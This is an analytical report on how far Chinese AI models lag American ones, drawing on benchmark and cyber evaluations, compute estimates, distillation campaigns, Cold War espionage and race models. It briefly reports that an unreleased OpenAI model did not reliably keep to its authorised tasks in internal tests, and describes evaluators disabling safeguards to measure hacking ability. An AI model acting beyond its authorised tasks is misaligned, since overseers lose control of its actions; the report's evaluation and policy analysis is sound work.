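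CAISI estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of test problems together. A model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ − θ)). CAISI then rescales ability so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a problem. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's tests, Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times V4's odds of solving a problem, and GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times, although V4 had matched Opus 4.6 on the tests DeepSeek chose.

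| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME (competition mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly hidden | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

All three models score near the maximum on the public tests in this table, which leaves little room for a gap to show. Developers can also train towards public questions, either on purpose or because the answers are on the internet. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that an outside company hosting a Chinese model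 for testers may run a degraded version, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

CAISI is part of the American government, so readers might suspect it of choosing tests that favor American models, but it says it committed to its tests before seeing any results. It weights five fields equally, and the gap would be much smaller if mathematics had most of the weight.

### Estimates of cyber skill

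Governments pay particular attention to AI models' hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in this area, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which each model could attempt five times. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The higher figure comes from longer exercises, chiefly a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that exercise, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

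UK AISI regards the long exercises as weaker evidence, since it has few of them and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. It made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

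Later that month UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target. The strongest American models did so for about 20 of the 41. The institutes published no estimate of the lag in months and called the results preliminary, because Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from this one set of 41 problems.

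Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how far the estimates for one model can spread:

- CAISI's parent agency put it about four months behind the leading American systems on cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months, in an estimate of 16 October 2026.
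- Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Anthropic's own restricted model, Mythos, as The Straits Times also reported.
- The security firm Irregular saw it complete three of 13 attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, completed nine of 10 in a separate test whose scenarios were not identical.
- Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* covers a November trial by the firm A Security, in which GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

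Someone could cite Anthropic's or A Security's figures to argue that China had drawn level, or Irregular's to argue that the United States had a wide lead. A Security's trial deserves less weight than the government tests, because the company ran the models inside its own product and used no Anthropic model. GLM-5.3 probably lagged by four to seven months on cyber skills in the autumn of 2026.

Estimates of overall ability differ slightly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a six-month lag, although its cyber skills trailed by only four months.

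| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, many skills | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2, many skills | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

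Forecasts of China's lag are less reliable than measurements of it. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the lag could grow to nine months as export controls constrain Chinese firms and American firms block distillation, which probably accounts for some of the Chinese models' scores.

### Counting chips and data centres

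Analysts can also base estimates on inputs such as chip sales and the power supply of data centres. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, takes about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the servers and cooling is included, so a 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 of them. If the site holds less efficient Chinese chips, the same calculation overstates its computing power.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that America has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and that Chinese models lag by about six and a half months. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the compute behind the best models grows fourfold each year, which is close to common estimates, a sixteenfold advantage would amount to a two-year lead. Distillation and efficient Chinese algorithms may explain some of the difference, and American firms also use many of their chips to serve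 customers. The chip count may also be wrong. Ahmed reports that Chinese laboratories rent chips abroad, which a count of the chips inside China misses.

Analysts estimate a model's training compute in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. DeepSeek published the details of V3, its main model of December 2024, which used about 37 billion of its weights on each piece of text and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. Each weight used needs about six operations per piece, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the figure that Epoch AI lists. OpenAI and xAI publish no such details, so Epoch labels its estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 "speculative" and leaves the newest closed models blank. Analysts therefore know more about the training of the Chinese models than of the American ones.

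Training compute is a poor guide to ability. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute to train as GPT-5, yet it scored lower. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, used a fifth as much as the original GPT-4 from 2023 and scored 20 points higher.

### The DeepSeek shock

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. This view was common in Washington, where officials expected the export controls of 2022 and 2023 to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of this kind only four months earlier. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and it let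 anyone download the weights.

A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. The investor Marc Andreessen said R1 was AI's Sputnik moment. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and within days Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China's.

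The price frightened investors most. DeepSeek was widely said to have trained its model for $6 million, while American firms were planning to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres. The $6 million figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. The final training run used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated soon afterwards that DeepSeek's servers had cost more than $1 billion. The further training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, according to the account DeepSeek published in *Nature* in September 2025.

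So investors were comparing the rent for one successful training run with the entire building programmes of companies that also serve hundreds of millions of users, when they should have compared it with the cost of a similar run in America. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost that was low but in line with the usual fall in prices. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, but later tests mostly supported his view.

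Epoch AI scores DeepSeek's improved R1, released in May 2025, at 142.2, just under the 142.7 of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. That is a lag of about five months. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and found them behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to its parent agency, NIST. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took this to mean that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The fear that DeepSeek's models would be cheaper was partly justified later, since its V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI could compare them.

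During the weeks of panic over R1, comparing it with o1 also understated the American lead, because OpenAI had a stronger model, o3, that outsiders couldn't yet test. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 appeared, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Epoch AI later scored o3 about five points above the May version of R1.

American opinion had been wrong in both directions within a year. Schmidt's estimate of a two- or three-year American lead was far too high, and the belief that China had caught up was also wrong. Investors had more reason than politicians to revise their view, and Nvidia's shares were back above their earlier level by the summer of 2025.

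### Does the fear of China outrun the measurements?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026 that many Americans are still reacting to the DeepSeek shock. Benchmarks have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet commentators keep saying that China is catching up or about to win. Amodei had written in September that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded that the obstacle to slowing down is more psychological than technical, because the demand for a bigger lead has no limit.

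She examines the advantages that people credit to China and argues that most do little for frontier AI:

| Supposed Chinese advantage | Qian's reply |
|---|---|
| Talented researchers are returning from America | Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025 |
| China generates about twice as much electricity | Industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and the shortage is of advanced chips and memory |
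| Surveillance and a closed internet provide more data | Both countries train largely on the same Western web pages, and Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content |

Her reply on data depends on a change in how companies train models. She cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the first stage of training, which needs vast amounts of text, fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026. The later stage, which needs specialised exercises, rose from about 5 per cent to 55 per cent. Chinese companies still buy many of those exercises.

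Qian's argument about electricity is convincing, because electricity can't be used to train models without chips. Her talent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only people who had already settled in America by 2019 and leaves out students who never left China. 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top graduates are staying there. Qian's only evidence that China isn't hiding capabilities is the scores of released models.

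Other observers think the gap really is small. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called it "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described it as "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), the index found that R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025 and that the American lead was 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at a record low of 3 per cent on 5 October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, repeated the figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

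These percentages are hard to interpret. Lea compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and the best Anthropic model had 83.4. The DeepSeek model's score was 2.8 per cent lower, but it lost 14 per cent more marks. When scores are near a test's maximum, a small percentage gap can represent many months of progress. Stanford's figure may have a different flaw. The previous year's edition took its comparison from a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Scores there have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the percentage gap and change nothing else.

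The number of competing Chinese companies is a better argument for fragility. Gul contrasts three leading American laboratories with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns leading. An analyst who watches only the current Chinese leader can miss the next one, as most people missed DeepSeek. The gap can also widen quickly. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by September, behind newer American models.

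Qian's opponents often accept her numbers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China" (quoted by 80,000 Hours) and that every month therefore counts. Qian estimates a similar gap but draws the opposite conclusion. They disagree about how much harm would follow if the lead shrank. This is the question of decisiveness in the race models, and no benchmark measures it.

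### What released models hide

On 6 October 2026, the day after Lea's report, OpenAI showed how incomplete such comparisons are. Under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs might contain errors. The manuscripts let outsiders infer a minimum for the model's ability in mathematics, but not its index score or how good it was at hacking or AI research.

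Companies also withheld or delayed other strong models in 2026. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because of its hacking ability. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks, for safety tests. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low because leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

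A worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a Chinese model comes out four months after the American model it matches. Outsiders see a lag of four months. What matters for the race is when each developer had the model working, and the American one may have held its model back before releasing it, as may the Chinese one. The true lag is

visible lag + American delay − Chinese delay.

| | Chinese developer releases at once | Chinese developer waits 3 months | Chinese developer waits 6 months |
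|---|---|---|---|
| American developer releases at once | 4 months | 1 month | China leads by 2 months |
| American developer waits 3 months | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| American developer waits 6 months | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months |

A visible lag of four months is really seven if only the leader holds its best model back for three months, and really one if only the follower does. If both wait equally long, the visible lag is accurate. With delays like those of o3 (nearly four months) and GLM-5.3 (two weeks), a visible lag of four months would really be about seven and a half.

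American developers probably hold back more than Chinese ones. They have stopped or limited releases over safety, and they can charge for access to a closed model later, while Chinese firms gain users by publishing quickly. This reasoning applies only to companies that want customers, and it would fail if Beijing told its best laboratories to keep their progress secret. The visible lag is four to eight months, and each side may be delaying releases by up to four months, so the true lag could be anywhere from zero to a year.

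Chinese analysts have a harder time estimating the gap. When UK AISI and CAISI compared American models with Kimi K3, they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The public versions refuse many hacking requests. An American official can download a Chinese model and remove its safeguards, but a Chinese official who tests a public American model sees less hacking ability than its developer can. Beijing is therefore more likely than Washington to underestimate its rival's hacking ability.

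### A tested model without a settled score

Even full access to a model may not reveal how capable it is. METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It did not regard the figures as robust, and it had warned earlier that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

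Estimates of long horizons are unstable because, when a model's horizon lies beyond the longest tasks in a test, the tester has to guess how fast its success falls off on longer ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 80 per cent of them, so its odds of success are four to one. If the odds halve each time the task length doubles, the horizon, where the odds are one to one, is 64 hours. If they halve only with every second doubling, it is 256 hours. The test data may fit both assumptions almost equally well.

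METR's highest reading for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times its lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If time horizons double about every four months, which is close to several recent estimates, the two readings are about 18 months of progress apart. Even the readings of 11.3 and 71 hours are more than ten months of progress apart. Both differences are larger than any 2026 estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models. If METR's figures were the only evidence, an analyst could rank a Chinese model with a horizon of 40 hours as clearly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol or clearly behind it, depending on which reading the analyst used.

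Comparisons between models tested in the same way are more reliable, because an error common to both may cancel out. This is one reason to trust CAISI's estimates of how far Chinese models lag more than a single headline score. The errors cancel less well when the test has become too easy for one model, which happens most often with the leader.

### Programmes that release nothing

All these estimates concern companies that sell or publish their models. A state programme for military or intelligence use would release no models to test, so outsiders could detect it only through its people, chips and buildings. A joint report on Chinese AI models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has an annex on Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, another on state support for Chinese developers, and a separate classified annex. American officials evidently know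 or suspect things about Chinese AI that public estimates omit.

Epoch's compute figures give a rough idea of how large a secret programme could be without being noticed. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models of early 2026. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at a third of its maximum speed, could do that much work in about 20 days. Chinese cloud companies run clusters of that size for ordinary customers, so one more would not stand out. The experiments beforehand would take much more compute, as they did for DeepSeek, but they can be spread over months and sites. Matching Grok 4 would be far more conspicuous, because the same cluster would need nearly five years to reach Epoch's speculative figure for that model's training compute, and a 100,000-chip cluster would need about six months.

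A Chinese programme at the level of China's public laboratories would therefore be easy to hide, while one far ahead of them would need either a very large data centre or an algorithm that nobody else had found. Satellites might reveal the data centre, but not the algorithm. An American programme would face fewer limits, because the United States has more chips among which to hide it. A government could also train an existing model further for hacking or weapons design, which takes much less compute and leaves almost nothing for a satellite to photograph.

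## Espionage and distillation: what stolen knowledge does to estimates

Employees can copy algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph, so spies can reach parts of AI development that tests of released models and counts of chips miss. What they steal can correct a government's estimate of the gap with its rival, or shrink the gap by giving the government methods it can use to catch up, and many thefts do both.

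### The Soviet atomic spies

In the autumn of 1941 Soviet agents in Britain obtained a secret official finding that an atomic bomb was feasible. The next spring the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and inferred that the work had become secret. The most valuable reports came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on its British team, gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, six weeks before the first test. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, separately reported on the same design.

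Lavrenty Beria, the police chief who ran the Soviet atomic bomb project, suspected that the Americans had planted the stolen material to mislead him, and had his scientists check it. He then chose to copy the American design for the first Soviet bomb because it had already worked. The scientists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951.

The historian David Holloway thought, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so the spies saved it roughly two years. A committee of the US Congress had estimated in 1951 that they saved at least 18 months. But spies could not supply uranium, which was scarce. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, told a colleague that the 100 or so tonnes of uranium oxide the Red Army found in Germany had saved about a year.

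Espionage therefore explains only about half of the American error over the first Soviet atomic test, which came in 1949 and which the CIA had thought most likely in mid-1953. Even without spies, the Soviet Union would probably have beaten that forecast.

American leaders knew very little about the leak. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin reacted with so little interest that Truman thought Stalin had not understood. A Soviet defector in Canada exposed one British atomic spy that September, but investigators did not identify Fuchs until September 1949, the month in which Truman announced the Soviet test.

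Fuchs also told Moscow how much uranium-235 and plutonium American plants were making, from which Soviet scientists could estimate the number of bombs. The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947, and few Americans knew how small the arsenal was. Yet Fuchs's reports do not seem to have slowed the Soviet programme.

### A theft of AI secrets in court

The clearest modern case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, he copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains AI. Google did not discover the theft until December 2023, when he was already running an AI company in China.

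To convict Ding of economic espionage under American law, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. They did not have to show that any Chinese laboratory built a better model with the files, so an analyst cannot tell from the verdict how many months, if any, to add to an estimate of Chinese progress.

Companies in the same country also accuse each other of theft. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken its secrets before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Theft of this kind can make estimates wrong for both the American company that lost the secrets and the one that gained them.

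### Distillation on a large scale

A developer can distil a rival's model using only the answers the model gives its users, without an employee inside the rival's laboratory. American companies distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when competitors distil their models without permission, in breach of their terms of access.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An exchange is one request to Anthropic's model Claude and the answer.

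| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Named, without a comparable total |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

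According to Anthropic, the companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and carrying out long tasks. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its own AI research. Before it released GLM-5.3, Z.ai sought the hacking skills of leading American models, but gave up on Anthropic's Fable because its safeguards spoiled the attempt.

The count for Alibaba grew fast. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), a cybersecurity newsletter, describes a letter in which Anthropic told American lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Even if all of those fell in May or later, the September total leaves more than 122 million for the eight weeks after 5 June, a daily rate at least two and a half times as high. Either the campaign sped up sharply or the first count missed much of it. Anthropic's estimate of the theft was uncertain by tens of millions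 of exchanges even though its own computers recorded them.

### The American advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it made their work faster and cheaper. They also warned, according to ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, that better Chinese models could strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks.

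The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, but two of those models came out later. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It updated both models afterwards, so the agencies may have meant the updates, and a loose date doesn't refute the accusation. But nobody can use the list to work out how much the original R1, the model that frightened investors, relied on American models.

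The effect of "billions of tokens" is also hard to estimate. Ten billion would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. The practice could still matter, because the later stages of training use far less text and shape the skills that the companies wanted most. Anthropic says that in its own experiments distillation greatly improved a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it did not estimate how many months any Chinese company gained.

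China rejected the advisory the next day. Its commerce ministry called the charges groundless and accused Washington of double standards and of seeking an industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The article adds that Beijing had itself accused American developers in July of training on Chinese examples. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry also called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

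The companies said almost nothing. Moonshot declined to comment, and AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to its questions. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September claims either.

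An Bo, who heads the AI department at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gave a more specific answer in a Chinese-language article from the Global Times group, *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据* (冯, 2026). He argued that the public evidence does not fit the claim that distillation is the core of the companies' work, because it shows them getting good results from fewer chips through better designs. He did not deny that they had used American models' answers. Writers at Just Security think China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

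These last two positions are compatible. Chinese models do better than China's supply of chips would suggest, which American officials attribute to theft and Chinese experts to ingenuity. Working out how much each contributed would require the companies' training records. The Korea Times quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute as saying that the charges were "still contested allegations" but that Washington might have to treat the outputs of American models as a form of technology transfer.

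### What a distilled model's score measures

Suppose a Chinese model matches an American model six months older, but without distillation would have matched one twelve months older. An official who fears that the model will be used for hacking should use the six-month gap, since a copied skill works as well as one developed independently. The twelve-month gap is the relevant figure for judging how China would fare without access to American models. Test scores measure only the six-month gap, so the twelve-month figure depends on a guess about how much distillation helped.

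Anthropic argued in February that people who don't know about distillation misread Chinese progress as proof that export controls have failed. The reasoning is fair, but Anthropic has a stake in it because it supports export controls and sells the models being distilled. It attributes Chinese progress "in significant part" to distillation but does not say how large a part. If the true share is small, officials who accept its account will overestimate how much a crackdown would slow Chinese firms.

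Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a stronger conclusion on the day of the advisory, saying that Chinese developers distil American models and so can "never get ahead". This assumes that a developer that copies can do nothing else. The Soviet physicists who copied the American bomb already had a better design. A Chinese developer can likewise learn from several American models, add its own methods and overtake each of them at some tasks.

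Outsiders can distill only the models they can use. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos, which it does not offer to the public. Successful distillation could therefore narrow the gap between released models without reducing the lead of internal models, and a comparison of public scores would then understate the leader's advantage.

Testers may not even know which model they are testing. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's, and that DeepSeek did something similar with selected users. A tester who paid for access to Moonshot's service during that period might have graded Claude by mistake. Testers who download the weights and run the model themselves avoid this problem.

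### What each side learns from the theft

A victim that discovers a theft has to guess what else the thief took. On 2 February 1950 British police arrested Fuchs, who had attended discussions of the hydrogen bomb before he left Los Alamos in 1946. Two weeks later Herbert Loper, an American general involved in nuclear planning, argued that the Soviet Union might already be producing hydrogen bombs. Military leaders pressed for an all-out effort, and in March Truman approved a larger hydrogen bomb programme than the one he had ordered in January. The Soviet Union did not test a thermonuclear weapon until August 1953, and the early American design that Fuchs knew about turned out not to work.

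The same reasoning would apply to a laboratory that found a spy among its engineers. The laboratory might know which files he had opened in the past year but not what he had photographed, remembered or passed on by word of mouth. A cautious government would assume that the rival had everything, including the weights of the best internal model. That assumption would be sensible for security measures such as changing passwords, but it would be a poor guide to the rival's strength, because the rival might lack the chips or staff to use the files.

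A company whose model is distilled can also learn about its rival and the rival's users. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could see which skills MiniMax wanted. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day. The user requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on to Anthropic contained more sensitive material, including surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic thought probably had ties to the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database. An intelligence agency might have spent months trying to get this information.

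A company that sends a rival's model millions of questions gathers training material and learns what the model can do. If American developers manage to cut off access, Chinese developers will lose both. Beijing would then know less about the American lead and might overestimate it. The three American agencies also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A Chinese analyst who received these answers might underestimate American models, which would be the more dangerous error if Beijing were deciding how hard to press in a crisis.

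Uren doubts that Washington can cut off access. The resellers who supply American models to China also serve students, professors and ordinary programmers, who often pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, so the trade would survive even if Chinese laboratories stopped sending their own requests. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' exchanges with the models to Chinese developers, so a count of the laboratories' requests leaves out some of the material they receive.

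### Do spies make a race safer?

The argument that spying makes estimates of a rival's capabilities more accurate follows from the bargaining models, in which neither side can believe the other's claims of strength. A spy's report doesn't depend on the rival's honesty, so it can correct an estimate that no official statement could. Plans to deter a rival's AI programme by threatening sabotage also rely on spies to find out how far the programme has got.

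The opposing argument is that spies steal methods as well as information, which shrinks the leader's advantage and angers the victim. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can show how much this matters. In this example, two rivals have an enmity of 1, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and the best performer always wins. The leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is 0.7. In the last two rows, a theft closes half the gap and raises the follower's capability to 1.1.

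| What spies do | Leader's safety level | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each side knows only its own capability | 0.75 | Leader | 25% |
| Report both sides' capabilities accurately | 0.8 | Leader | 20% |
| Also close half the gap, and both sides know it | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
| Also close half the gap, and only the follower knows it | 0.8 | Follower | About 60% |

Information alone makes this race slightly safer, but the stolen capability triples the risk. In the last row the leader keeps its precautions because it still thinks it is far ahead, and the follower overtakes by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.4. Information lowers the risk in this example because the leader starts well ahead. If the follower's capability had been 1.4, accurate reports alone would have raised the risk from 25 to 90 per cent.

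Hostility also affects the risk in the model. If enmity were 0.5 in the third row, the risk would be 20 per cent instead of 60, so a spy scandal that doubled enmity would triple the risk. Scandals probably don't have so large an effect. Governments expect rivals to spy on them, so discovering one more agent changes little unless the agent held an especially sensitive post.

Uren cites a Reuters report that the Trump administration had planned in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The three agencies still published their advisory in September, shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, and it drew a threat of countermeasures. The charge that Beijing probably knew about the distillation may do more lasting harm than the distillation itself, because it turns a dispute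 between companies into evidence of a government's intentions. Beijing could have known about the distillation without ordering it.

The Cold War offers evidence for both arguments, sometimes from the same episode. From 1981 Soviet leaders ordered their spies abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and in November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the Able Archer exercise. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said his colleagues sent Moscow the alarming reports it had asked for, even though they didn't believe them. Soviet espionage was therefore feeding the fear it was supposed to test. But Gordievsky also convinced British officials that the fear was real, and his reports helped to persuade Ronald Reagan to soften his language. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported at the time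 that no attack was coming. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war, so it is unclear how much either man reduced the danger.

No comparable evidence exists for AI, since the public hears mainly about spies who fail. Hall was never tried, and his name became public only in the 1990s. Few people had heard of George Koval, who spied on the American plants that made materials for the bomb, until Russia honoured him in 2007. An AI race could be over long before such disclosures are made. Nearly all the detailed accusations so far have also come from American companies and agencies and concern Chinese ones, and no similar public account exists of what American agencies have learned inside Chinese laboratories.

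## War games and strategic analysis: would a state attack a rival's AI programme on a guess?

Spies, benchmarks and chip counts can help a government estimate a rival's AI capabilities, but it must still decide how to respond. As far as the public record shows, no government has yet had to decide whether to attack another's AI programme. The evidence on how a government would choose comes from war games, in which people act as governments, and from strategists, who disagree about how real leaders would behave.

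### Forty-three games of an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams compete to build advanced AI. Its designers worked out the first full set of rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019. Three of them ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes observations from these games.

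Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team invents two actions to take and decides where to put its research effort. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep a choice secret from everyone but the facilitator. Research advances through a technology tree with four levels, and the top level is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The facilitator settles many outcomes by judgement and dice, including whether the finished AI is safe.

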